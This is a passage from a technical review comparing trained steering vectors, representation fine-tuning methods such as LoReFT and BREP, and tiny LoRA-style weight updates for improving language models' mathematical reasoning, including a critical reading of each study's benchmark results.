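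Steering vectors at layers 23 and 24 of the Qwen model scored about 21% under sampling, while those at neighbouring layers scored above 35%. Sinii and colleagues traced the problem to the normalisation step at the start of layer 25, which rescales the hidden state before the layer reads it. A vector trained to act just after this step worked about as well as one at layer 25. A poor result at one layer can therefore reflect the network's architecture rather than where reasoning takes place.

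A vector trained at one layer does not turn into the vectors trained at later layers as it passes through the network. Within a few layers, the change it causes is nearly at right angles to the vectors trained there. By the end of the network, however, the average changes from most layers' vectors point in similar directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75. The exception is the last layer's vector, at about 0.21. Steering at many different layers can apparently have a similar effect on the output, which may be why the choice of layer matters so little in the middle of the network.

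### A one-word prefix

A vector added at the last layer passes through no further layers, so it can only raise or lower the scores of particular tokens by fixed amounts. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector points most strongly towards the token "To". It is added at every position, but it changes the probabilities most at the first token of the solution, where it makes "To" much more likely.

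Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and put "To" at the start of the untrained model's solution. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points under both sampling and greedy decoding, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. Full tuning with reinforcement learning adds 29.5 points under sampling and 21.2 under greedy decoding, so adding this one word achieves roughly a third of the gain under sampling and half under greedy decoding.

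The model could already write worked steps, and it is presumably more likely to do so when a solution starts with "To find Mia's change, we" than when it starts with a number.

The effect is weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the last-layer vector boosts "Step" and adds 3 points under sampling but only 0.1 under greedy decoding. The prefix "Step" does better than the vector under greedy decoding, perhaps because the vector keeps boosting the same tokens after they stop being useful. When Sinii and colleagues trained both models on a different dataset, the last-layer vectors boosted the same two words.

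The best middle-layer vectors raise the Qwen model's score by about 26 points under sampling, well over twice as much as the prefix "To" does, so the prefix doesn't explain the whole gain.

### How the second-to-last vector works

A vector at layer 26 passes through just one more layer, which makes its effect possible to trace. Sinii and colleagues added the trained vector at different points inside layer 27 and measured the accuracy each time:

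- After the whole layer, so that it affected only the final token scores. Accuracy fell to about the level of the last-layer vector.
- Between the attention heads and the MLP. More than half of the gain remained.
- Into one part of one attention head at a time. Most parts made little difference, but adding the vector to the values of one particular head closed the rest of the gap.

An attention head averages the tokens' values using weights that add up to 1, so adding a constant to every value raises the result by that constant, whatever the weights are. For example, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and values of 4 and 10, the result is 5.8, and adding 2 to both values raises it to 7.8. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the result rises from 8.8 to 10.8. The vector thus doesn't need to change the attention weights. It adds a constant to the MLP's input, and the MLP turns this into different outputs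 for different hidden states.

This account ignores the normalisation step before the heads, but a direct test supports it. A vector trained from scratch between the heads and the MLP scored 38.8%, at least as high as the original. The layer-26 vector makes the model more likely to start with "To", to choose words such as "calculations" over "solution", and to write line breaks and the marker that opens a Python comment. Sinii and colleagues suggest that choosing "calculations" may keep the model from finishing too early.

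In Llama, adding the vector after the heads kept about 70% of the gain, and no single head accounted for the rest.

### Using the vectors in related models

Sinii and colleagues also took the complete set of vectors from one model and inserted it, without any adjustment, into another of the same family and size. Some of these transfers worked almost perfectly, and others did nothing. The scores are averages over the six benchmarks:

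| Receiving model | Source of the vectors | No vectors | Transferred | Own vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Base model | 13.4% | 23.2% | 23.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math model | 12.0% | 30.0% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Math model | 35.8% | 34.8% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, base model's template | Base model | 3.3% | 17.0% | 21.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, main template | Base model | 11.8% | 11.7% | 26.1% |

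The two Llama rows use the same model and vectors and differ only in the template, the fixed text that surrounds each question. The transferred vectors added almost 14 points with the template written for the base model, but nothing with the template from the main experiments. The apparent transfer behind the gain with the base-model template may therefore be largely an effect of helping the model handle an unfamiliar template. The Qwen results are better evidence for shared directions, though the transfer into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed.

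### Full tuning, LoRA and vectors at the same layer

The comparisons so far vary both the kind of change and the number of layers altered, because full tuning and LoRA normally alter every layer. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) confined all three methods to one layer, so that only the kind of change differed.

The researchers first used reinforcement learning to train a copy of each model. They then trained the vectors to make the original model's next-token probabilities resemble the copy's. The experiments therefore test how well a fixed edit can imitate the result of reinforcement learning, but not whether training the vectors directly on rewards would produce the same edit.

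Imitation with vectors at several layers (layers 5 to 20 by default) recovered over 85% of the gain from full tuning on most of the mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following tasks. For Qwen3-4B, the vectors had 40,960 trained parameters, about one for every 100,000 in the model. The reported scores for vectors that learned from the original model's own text come from the training problems, but recovery was similar on separate test problems when the vectors learned from the teacher's solutions.

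Cai and colleagues then trained one layer at a time. Full tuning and LoRA worked at every depth they tried. Fixed vectors worked in the lower and middle layers but did poorly near the output, and longer training didn't help. The training signal was about as strong near the output as in the early layers, so a weak signal can't explain the poor results there. Cai and colleagues report these results only in plots.

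To see what the vectors lacked near the output, they let the hidden state set the strength, as CLAS does:

h → h + σ(a·h)·v

Here a is trained, and σ keeps the strength between 0 and 1. This edit adds only one direction, but it improved results at all four late layers tested. A version with the same number of trained parameters but a constant strength did not. With 16 directions instead of one, performance approached that of full tuning.

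In the late layers, most of the learned strengths were close to 0 or 1, so the vectors were mostly either on or off. The logit lens showed that vectors near the output pointed towards "Wait", "But", "perhaps" and "Alternatively". These words help at some points in a trace and do harm at others, which may be why the vectors had to be switched on and off. A vector added earlier passes through more layers, which can give the same addition different effects on different tokens. The last-layer vectors of Sinii and colleagues fit this explanation, since they were also the weakest or close to it.

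Vectors in the lower and middle layers had no recognisable theme under the logit lens, and their token scores were about as spread out as those of random directions. This casts doubt on an interpretation in Sinii and colleagues' first study. They had a language model sort the 50 tokens closest to each vector into topics, found words such as "correctness" and "precision" at layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and concluded that Llama checks its steps at that layer. A language model can usually find some topic in 50 words, so a fair test would also have it sort the tokens closest to random vectors. However, the models and training methods differ between the studies, so the layer 17 readings could still be meaningful.

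Cai and colleagues also ranked directions by how much the hidden states normally vary along them. The top tenth contained only 1% to 2% of a trained vector's squared length, compared with 10% for a random direction. Vectors confined to the top 30% of directions gave no meaningful improvement. This may be one reason why computed vectors so rarely raise accuracy. High-variance directions, such as those for topic or length, can easily dominate the difference between two group averages, while the useful directions seem to lie elsewhere. Nobody in these studies has tested this explanation.

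More than one direction can be useful. On science questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 67.5% with its first set of vectors. Cai and colleagues then trained seven more sets, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, and the eighth still scored 62.0%. By contrast, when Sinii and colleagues trained vectors at right angles to each other at a single layer, accuracy fell with each new vector. Alternatives may be harder to find when only one layer can be edited.

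### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris and colleagues took the reduction much further, though with a method that changes weights instead of hidden states. In Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, the method is called TinyLoRA. It changes each weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W, which splits the matrix into directions ranked by importance. TinyLoRA uses the top two directions. The matrices P₁ to Pᵤ are small, random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which several weight matrices can share.

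In the simplest case, each weight matrix has a single number v, and the formula becomes

W′ = W + v·UΣPVᵀ

Everything after v is fixed before training, so v sets how much of a predetermined change to apply. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model has 196 such matrices. With 13 numbers in total, each would control about 15 matrices.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% on GSM8K after reinforcement learning that trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes), and 95% with 120 numbers. Supervised training on reference solutions gave 83% and 84%, respectively, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

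Morris and colleagues attribute this to what each method has to learn. A reference solution contains hundreds of wording choices, and supervised training can't distinguish the ones that matter, so it treats them all as targets. In reinforcement learning, the reward indicates only whether a solution worked, which is at most one bit of information. Over many samples, choices that contribute to success are consistently rewarded, and the effects of irrelevant choices average out.

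Another possible explanation is that in the supervised runs the model learned from text someone else had written, while in reinforcement learning it learned from its own. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the results might change if supervised training used the model's own output. Cai and colleagues' results also suggest that the source of the text matters. Their vectors could imitate a reinforcement-trained version of the same model, but did much worse with teachers trained in other ways, and training collapsed with some of those teachers. Supervised training on the model's own correct solutions would show whether TinyLoRA needs the reward or just text the model wrote itself.

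The gain from training 13 numbers is also uncertain. In the text, the untrained model scores 76% on GSM8K, which implies a gain of 15 points. In a table of models trained on harder problems, the same untrained model scores 88.2% and the version with 13 trained numbers scores 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points. Different prompts or scoring rules could explain the discrepancy. The 76% may also be the wrong model's score, since the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scores 76.0% in the table.

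Results on harder problems are better evidence. Training 13 parameters raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 from 64.6% to 74.6%, while full tuning raised it to 78.2%. Averaged over six benchmarks, training 13 parameters recovered about two thirds of the gain from full tuning, and training 196 recovered 87%.

### Does training only bring out existing abilities?

Sinii and colleagues interpret their vectors as evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens abilities a model already has rather than creating new ones. A fixed vector adds the same numbers for every problem, so it can hardly contain a method for solving equations. If it raises accuracy as much as full tuning does, the method must already be in the frozen weights.

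The argument rests on what they call a working assumption, which their experiments don't test, that a steering vector can amplify existing features but can't create new ones. This is less obvious for vectors at every layer than for a single vector, because together they can hold far more information. TinyLoRA strengthens the argument. Its 26 bytes are too few to store much mathematics, so nearly all the knowledge behind the 91% must already have been in the model. Morris and colleagues propose that only the style has to change, for instance towards longer solutions.

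The training loop also supports this view, since it can only reinforce solutions that the model already writes. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, each update uses 128 problems with 16 solutions each. At Qwen2.5-1.5B's initial success rate of 0.6%, such a batch would contain about a dozen rewarded solutions, and the vectors would at first learn only from comparing those few with the failures. The hybrids of base and reasoning models also suggested that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use what it knows. Cai and colleagues cite similar evidence from Yue and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning makes models more likely to succeed on the first attempt without extending the range of problems they can solve.

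Full tuning may still add abilities that a small edit can't reach. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Morris and colleagues report an average of 55.0% with about 100,000 trained parameters and 59.5% with full tuning. The gap on AIME 2024 is 10 points, though that is only three problems.

The gains may partly reflect better formatting, which is a serious objection to their size but less so to the conclusion. In the transfer experiments, vectors raised Qwen2.5-7B from 12.0% to 36.4%. The instruction-tuned version scored 35.8% without vectors, and its own vectors added just 3 points. Most of the base model's gain therefore only brought it to the level that ordinary instruction tuning had already reached. Reinforcement learning did teach the base model something if "ability" includes writing a full solution and putting the answer where the scoring program checks for it, but these experiments give little sign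 of new mathematical ability.

The results also depend heavily on the model family. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models need about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and that Llama barely improves with fewer than five. In Sinii and colleagues' first study, vectors brought the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 51.4% on MATH, but the much larger Llama-3.1-8B to only 22.1%. This is compatible with the latent-ability view, since the two families may have learned different amounts of mathematics before the vectors were trained. Because the families differ so much, a striking result on Qwen is weak evidence about models in general.

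Qwen's training data may also have included the test problems or close copies of them, as Morris and colleagues suggest. In that case the vectors would be bringing out memorised answers instead of reasoning. An exam held after a model's release offers a partial check. Qwen2.5-Math-7B came out in September 2024, and the AIME 2025 exam was held the following February. Sinii and colleagues report that vectors at all layers raised this model's score from 1.7% to 12.6% on AIME 2025 and from 6.7% to 24.3% on AIME 2024. Memorised answers can't explain the improvement on the later exam. With only 30 problems in each exam, the smaller improvement on AIME 2025 could mean that memorisation helped on AIME 2024, or just that the 2025 problems were harder for the model.

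Two of the four studies come from the same group, so independent confirmation matters. Cai and colleagues provide some. They recovered most of the gains with fixed vectors in five other models and on tasks beyond mathematics, but their vectors were trained to copy a teacher. TinyLoRA supports the claim that very small changes are enough, but it changes weights rather than hidden states. Neither study repeats the original experiment, which trained vectors from rewards alone.

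## Representation fine-tuning and its comparison with weight updates

Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning add the same numbers to every hidden state. Representation fine-tuning learns a function that uses each hidden state to compute how to change it, and is usually trained on worked solutions instead of rewards. Ordinary fine-tuning can use the same solutions, so researchers can directly compare editing hidden states with changing weights.

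### From a borrowed state to a learned one

A subspace swap replaces part of a hidden state h with the matching part of a donor state s:

h → h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh)

The swap needs a donor run for every problem, but it takes only r numbers from the donor, the coordinates Rs. *ReFT* replaces these numbers with a prediction made from h itself:

h → h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The paper calls this edit LoReFT, for low-rank linear subspace ReFT. Its terms have these roles:

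- Rh gives the current position of the state along the r directions in R.
- Wh + b gives the target position. W has one row for each direction, and b holds r constants.
- Wh + b − Rh is the distance to move along each direction.
- Rᵀ turns those r distances into a change to the full hidden state.

The rows of R have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so RRᵀ is the identity matrix. Multiplying the edited state by R therefore gives

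Rh + (Wh + b − Rh) = Wh + b

which is exactly the target. Along any direction at right angles to the rows of R, the state doesn't change.

For a rank-1 example with two-number states, let R = (0.6, 0.8), W = (1, 0) and b = 3. The target is then the first entry of the state plus 3. The direction (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to R.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state h | (5, 0) | (2, 11) |
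| Position along R | 3 | 10 |
| Target, Wh + b | 8 | 5 |
| Distance to move along R | +5 | −5 |
| Edited state | (8, 4) | (−1, 7) |
| Position along (0.8, −0.6), before and after | 4 | −5 |

R points between the two axes, so the edit changes both entries of each state, but it doesn't change the component at right angles to R. The edit moves the two states in opposite directions, which adding a fixed vector can't do.

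LoReFT includes some simpler edits as special cases. If W equals R, the terms in h cancel and the edit adds the constant vector Rᵀb to every state, as ordinary steering does. If W and b are zero, the edit erases the component of the state that lies in the subspace.

A variant called DiReFT drops the subtraction and the requirement of right angles, which makes training faster:

h → h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

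This is close to LoRA in form. LoRA can't act on the residual stream directly, because the stream has no weights of its own.

### Where the edit acts and how it learns

LoReFT edits the hidden states of only the first p and last s prompt tokens, at a chosen set of layers. Each layer has its own R, W and b, which the edited positions can share. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, a rank-8 edit at all 32 layers, shared across positions, has about 2.1 million parameters, which matches the 0.031% of the model's parameters that *ReFT* reports.

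The edited tokens influence the solution through the attention heads, which can attend to them at every later step, and through the first generated token, which the model predicts from the last prompt token. The edit therefore adds a fixed amount of computation, however long the solution is.

Training uses forced text. For a prompt x and a reference solution y, the loss is

−Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

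where yᵢ is the i-th token of the solution. The gradient runs from the solution back through the attention heads to the edited tokens, and the optimiser uses it to adjust R, W and b.

### Short answers and worked arithmetic

The original 2024 experiments used models that are now old and weak, but they exposed a problem that later work has tried to fix. These are the accuracies for the first generation of LLaMA:

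| Model | Test | LoRA | DiReFT | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Commonsense, average of 8 tests | 74.7% | 79.0% | 80.2% |
| 13B | Commonsense, average of 8 tests | 80.5% | 82.2% | 83.3% |
| 7B | Arithmetic, average of 4 tests | 46.9% | 40.6% | 42.6% |
| 13B | Arithmetic, average of 4 tests | 51.1% | 48.0% | 49.6% |
| 7B | GSM8K only | 37.5% | 24.1% | 26.0% |
| 13B | GSM8K only | 47.5% | 35.8% | 38.1% |

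The model writes only its choice on the commonsense tests, but on the arithmetic tests it has to write out the steps before answering. The larger model's deficit comes almost entirely from GSM8K, whose problems take two to eight steps. On two sets of simpler word problems, MAWPS and SVAMP, LoReFT scored within about a point of LoRA.

*ReFT* suggests that the weakness arises because the effect of an edit to the prompt fades as the solution gets longer, and because the task is harder overall. Length can't be the whole explanation, because LoReFT with Llama-2 7B also did well at following everyday instructions, where replies can be long. GPT-4 preferred its replies to those of an older OpenAI model 85.6% of the time, compared with 81.5% for LoRA and 80.9% for full tuning. A long reply can probably keep a style set by the edited prompt even if some sentences are weak, whereas one wrong step can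 ruin a calculation.

*ReFT* took LoRA's scores from earlier papers, and LoRA trained about 27 times as many parameters as LoReFT. *ReFT* chose LoReFT's settings using development problems from the GSM8K training set, so settings meant for a different task probably don't explain LoReFT's poor GSM8K results.

### Bad openings or disturbed numbers?

Liang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning*, looked for the cause. They use "ReFT" as a general name, but the edit they diagnose is RED:

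h → w ⊙ h + b

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and w and b are trained vectors. Unlike LoReFT, this edit also acts on the tokens the model generates, so its failures may have a different cause.

To test the quality of the first steps, Liang and colleagues had the RED model write openings of various lengths for 100 GSM8K problems. The unedited base model then continued from each opening ten times. It did slightly worse with short openings than with no opening, and clearly worse with longer ones. They report these results only in a plot.

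They conclude that RED writes misleading first steps. But a longer opening contains more of RED's mistakes wherever in the solution those mistakes tend to occur. If the first steps were the main problem, short openings should already cause most of the damage. Their published example of a bad opening is also clumsy rather than wrong. The problem is about a farm with 30 cows and a zoo with twice as many. RED's opening uses x for the number of cows on the farm, gives the zoo's number as 2x, and then adds that the farm has 30.

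Their other diagnosis concerns how the model represents numbers. Language models represent a number's size roughly along one direction, which Liang and colleagues located with a probe. They then pushed the hidden states along this direction while the model added four-digit numbers. A push of 0.04 was enough to cause more than five errors per 1,000 additions, and over 1,000 of RED's changes to the hidden states were larger.

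At five errors per 1,000 additions, a solution with four additions would fail about 2% of the time. RED lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K by 6.2 points, so pushes near the threshold can explain only part of the loss.

A count of errors before and after their remedy gives the number diagnosis some support:

| Type of error | RED | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation, or confused or forgotten data | 52 | 29 |
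| Faulty logic, misunderstanding or invented data | 62 | 52 |

Errors with numbers fell by 44%, while the others fell by 16%. If misleading openings had been the main problem, one would expect a larger drop in the second row. The table doesn't include the unedited model, so it can't show how many of these errors RED caused.

### Editing eight tokens

The remedy, BREP, restricts RED in three ways. It trains on only the first 64 tokens of each solution, applies the edit only to the first eight generated tokens, and limits the length of the vector b. A controller of a type common in industrial machinery compares this length with a target and scales the training loss up or down, so learning slows as the vector approaches the target. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the final length was 0.61, compared with 1.07 for RED.

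Each cell gives accuracy on GSM8K and then on MATH-500:

| Model | Unedited | LoRA | RED | LoReFT | BREP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 80.0 / 40.4 | 81.1 / 39.3 | 73.8 / 41.5 | 78.8 / 37.0 | 82.8 / 42.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.3 / 59.8 | 87.9 / 43.7 | 82.9 / 58.1 | 84.1 / 42.6 | 91.6 / 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 95.4 / 81.2 | 96.4 / 80.8 | 95.7 / 78.2 | 93.6 / 78.8 | 96.9 / 82.0 |
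| Qwen3-8B | 95.1 / 82.0 | 95.1 / 81.8 | 87.9 / 54.2 | 87.1 / 72.4 | 95.3 / 82.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.5 / 84.2 | 96.6 / 84.4 | 93.5 / 63.2 | 88.5 / 73.0 | 96.8 / 84.6 |

BREP has the best score in every comparison, but for the Qwen models it beats the unedited model by at most 1.5 points, and by less than a point on MATH-500. Differences that small could be noise. The gains for Llama-3.1 are larger.

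The gain for Llama-3 may be slightly inflated. The lengths of 64 and 8 gave the best score among those tried, 82.8%, and the main results report the same score, so Liang and colleagues seem to have chosen the lengths on the test problems. The other lengths gave scores between 78.4% and 82.6%.

Much of BREP's advantage comes from the other methods making the models worse. LoRA lowered Llama-3.1's score on MATH-500 by 16 points, and RED lowered Qwen3-8B's by nearly 28. These models could already solve many of the problems, and training on 5,000 solutions written in a different style may have disrupted what they did well. BREP avoids this by leaving the model almost unchanged. For Qwen3-8B, the vector's final length was only 0.14. BREP's results are therefore better evidence that it avoids damage than that it teaches a model to reason.

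Restricting the edit to eight tokens seems to matter. When Liang and colleagues edited the whole solution instead, Llama-3's MATH-500 score fell from 42.7% to 37.6%, below the unedited model's 40.4%. This fits the idea that errors build up as the edit repeats. That buildup doesn't explain why the original LoReFT is weak, because LoReFT never edits the solution.

### Choosing tokens by attention

In *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Critical Representation Fine-tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) suspected that LoReFT edits the wrong prompt tokens, because the first and last few often have little to do with the problem. Their method, CRFT, keeps the LoReFT formula but selects tokens by how information flows through the attention heads.

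One version selects tokens that give more than 5% of their attention to themselves, on the theory that these tokens already contain the necessary information. Another selects tokens that receive, on average, more than 5% of the attention of later tokens. Other versions multiply the attention weights by a gradient, combine the two criteria, or select only from tokens that the layer below also selected. Every version edits 14 tokens per layer, as LoReFT does when it edits the first seven and last seven.

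Huang and colleagues tested 12 versions on GSM8K:

| Model | Unedited | LoReFT | CRFT, average of 12 | CRFT, best of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 14.6% | 29.0% | 31.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama-2 13B | 30.9% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 40.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 64.5% | 64.7% | 66.3% | 71.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.4% | 46.5% | 47.3% | 48.2% |

The best version beats LoReFT by 3.8 points on Llama-2 7B, but the average gain is 0.8 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. Choosing tokens by attention therefore probably helps a little.

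Editing random tokens works surprisingly well. In 11 runs on Llama-2 7B, it gave accuracies from 24.5% to 28.1%, with an average of 26.8%, compared with 14.6% for the unedited model. Well over half of CRFT's improvement therefore doesn't depend on choosing the right tokens. The model may be learning a general habit, such as writing the steps in the style of the GSM8K solutions, and edits to many different prompt tokens would be enough to teach it.

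Huang and colleagues also compared editing one layer with editing many, using a version of CRFT on the same model:

| Layers edited | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 14.6% |
| First layer only | 24.9% |
| Last layer only | 22.7% |
| First half | 30.5% |
| Second half | 24.6% |
| All | 29.6% |

A trained edit at the first layer alone achieves about two thirds of the gain from editing all layers. The 8-point gain from editing only the last layer is more surprising. If the edit acts after the layer, as in *ReFT*, no later layer can use the edited prompt tokens, so the edit can change only the first token of the solution. A gain of that size from one token would resemble the effect of the prefix "To" on the Qwen mathematics model.

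LoRA still did better than any version of CRFT. It reached 36.7% on Llama-2 7B with about six times as many trained parameters, and 38.5% with about 50 times as many.

### When an edit can imitate a weight change

For a single weight matrix M with input x, the equivalence is exact. Changing the weights by ΔM gives

(M + ΔM)x = Mx + ΔM·x

so an edit that adds ΔM·x to the output has the same effect. A whole layer is harder, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function between its matrices.

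Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out an approximation for small changes. Most current models use an MLP of the form

MLP(h) = D(φ(Gh) ⊙ Uh)

where G, U and D are weight matrices and φ is the nonlinear function. Shifting the input by Δh changes Gh by G·Δh, and changing the weights changes it by ΔG·h. The same holds for U. Both kinds of change enter the formula at the same point, so a shift of the input can do much of what a change to G and U does. It usually can't match both exactly, because Gh and Uh have more entries than h.

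A change to D, by contrast, acts on the output of the nonlinear function, so an edit after the MLP can reproduce it but an edit before the MLP generally can't.

Adila and colleagues recommend editing even later, at the end of the layer, after the model adds the MLP output back to the residual stream. For a fixed vector, the choice makes no difference, because adding it at either point produces the same sum. An edit that depends on its input can do more at the end of the layer, where it can read the whole residual stream. In one Llama model, the MLP output was only 40% to 70% as large as the full state at that point. LoReFT already edits this site, which *ReFT* chose by experiment.

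The end of the layer has a drawback too. The edit receives the sum of the incoming state x and the MLP output F(x), and it can't always separate them. Suppose x is a single number and F keeps positive numbers but turns negative ones into 0. Without an edit, an input of 2 gives 2 + 2 = 4, and an input of −2 gives −2 + 0 = −2. The weight change here can only rescale F, and the edit can only rescale the sum:

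| Desired outputs for 2 and −2 | Weight change | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and −2 | Yes, multiply F by 0 | No |
| 8 and −4 | No | Yes, multiply the sum by 2 |
| 6 and −4 | No | No |

Using both methods produces the last row. Halving F gives 3 and −2, and doubling the sum then gives 6 and −4. Real edits are less restricted than these, but the example shows why neither method can always replace the other.

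### Close to full tuning, on mostly short answers

Adila and colleagues tested a DiReFT-like edit of rank 8 at the end of every layer, training about 0.04% as many parameters as the full model. Its average accuracy over six tasks was within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full tuning, depending on the model.

The largest difference between the new edit and LoReFT was on ListOps, where the model evaluates a long nested expression. The new edit fell at most 3.1 points short of full tuning on this task, while LoReFT fell up to 16.9 points short. LoReFT's largest gap on any task was 20.4 points, on multiple-choice science questions.

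Most of these tasks reveal little about reasoning traces. Four of the six ask for a true-or-false answer, a choice between options or a single number. AQuA asks for a choice too, though its problems are mathematical. ListOps is long only in its input. GSM8K is the clearest test of a written solution:

| Model | Full tuning | LoRA | LoReFT | New edit, rank 8 | Fixed vectors, same sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
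| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.2% | 31.8% | 31.6% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 23.4% | 22.6% | 11.6% | 21.6% | 18.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 37.0% | 37.6% | 37.7% | 37.4% | 37.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.8% | 40.1% | 43.4% | 39.7% |

The rank-8 edit scores within 2 points of full fine-tuning, and fixed vectors at the same sites score within about 5 points of it. Letting the change depend on the hidden state helps on three of the four models, although the rank-8 edit also has over ten times as many trained parameters as the fixed vectors.

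Full fine-tuning is a weak baseline here. It left Qwen 3 4B with 37.0%, whereas Liang and colleagues report 95.1% for Qwen3-8B without any training. The difference in model size can hardly explain this gap. Perhaps training on GSM8K's short reference solutions replaced a better way of reasoning, or the answer format left little room for it. The results show that an edit can closely imitate fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuned model performs poorly.

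The theory doesn't explain why LoReFT did so much worse on some tasks. LoReFT edited the same site and every layer in this comparison, so neither the site nor the choice of layers can be the reason. But it edited only the last prompt token, or the first seven and last seven prompt tokens, which leaves most of a long ListOps expression unedited. If the new edit acts on every token, as a weight change does, its coverage may matter more than its site. Running LoReFT on every token would test this. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't fully separate the effect of where to edit from the effect of how to edit.

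LoReFT also did well on everyday instructions. With rank 16 at all layers of Llama-3.1-8B, it won 11.0% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo. The new edit won the same share, or 11.3% with a nonlinear function. Full fine-tuning won 11.5% and LoRA won 10.5%. The standard errors are around 0.5 points, so the methods are about equally good on this test.

Adila and colleagues also trained their edit with reinforcement learning on GSM8K. It raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 10.2% to 84.3%, while LoRA reached 81.5% with 13 times as many trained parameters. Most of the rise probably reflects changes in output format or length, because this model solves most of the harder MATH-500 problems under other conditions. The 2.8-point lead over LoRA is larger than the reported variation, but it comes from one small model.

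Combining the edit with LoRA has not clearly improved GSM8K scores over LoRA alone. When the two are trained together without restrictions, they learn nearly the same directions because both start by correcting the same errors. Adila and colleagues therefore restricted the edit to directions orthogonal to LoRA's. The combination scored 24.4% on Gemma and 38.8% on Qwen, compared with 23.8% and 38.3% for a slightly larger LoRA alone. On Llama-3.2-1B, the combination scored 31.1% and LoRA alone scored 31.2%.

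### How even the comparisons are

None of these studies gave LoRA and the hidden-state edits the same number of parameters, and only one describes a comparable search over settings for both:

| Study | Training data | Parameters trained by LoRA | Choice of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReFT* | Same datasets | 27 times as many (7B model) | Development problems for LoReFT; LoRA scores from earlier papers |
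| Liang and colleagues | 5,000 examples per method | Not reported | BREP's token counts apparently chosen on test problems |
| Huang and colleagues | GSM8K training set | 6 or 50 times as many | 12 versions of CRFT, two sizes of LoRA |
| Adila and colleagues | Same datasets | 10 to 13 times as many | Five learning rates per method, chosen on validation problems |

LoRA's extra parameters aren't necessarily an advantage. They can let the model learn more, but they can also do more damage when the training solutions are worse than what the model would write itself, as may have happened with Llama-3.1 in Liang and colleagues' study. Weight updates can also be very small, at least under reinforcement learning, where TinyLoRA raised accuracy by training only 13 parameters.

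In the best-matched of the four studies, LoRA beats the new hidden-state edit on GSM8K by only 0.2 to 1.0 points across all four models. LoRA leads by larger margins in *ReFT* and in Huang and colleagues' results. BREP beats LoRA, but mainly where LoRA made the model worse. Hidden-state edits did better against LoRA when the task was to express a concept, as in AxBench, or to learn from ten examples, as with two of the four models tested with CLAS.

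LoRA and LoReFT also differ in speed and storage. LoRA's changes can be merged into the weight matrices after training, so the model runs as fast as before. LoReFT adds a small calculation when the model processes the prompt, and an edit that acts on every token adds one at every generation step. But hidden-state edits need very little storage. The trained LoReFT edit for following instructions takes up less than a megabyte, so one copy of the model could serve many tasks, each with its own edit.
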